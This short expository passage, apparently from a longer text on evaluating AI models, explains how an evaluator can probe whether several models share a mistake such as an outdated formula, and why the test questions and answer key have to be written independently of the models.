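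The evaluator can also test for a particular mistake. If she suspects that the models all rely on an outdated formula, she can write questions with known answers that the formula gets wrong. If the models agree on wrong answers to these questions, their agreement on the original question is weak evidence that their answer is correct. If they get them right, she has ruled out that mistake but not others she hasn't thought of.

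Any such test has to be independent of the models. If the models write the questions and the answer key, a mistake they share can affect both, and the models will appear to pass.
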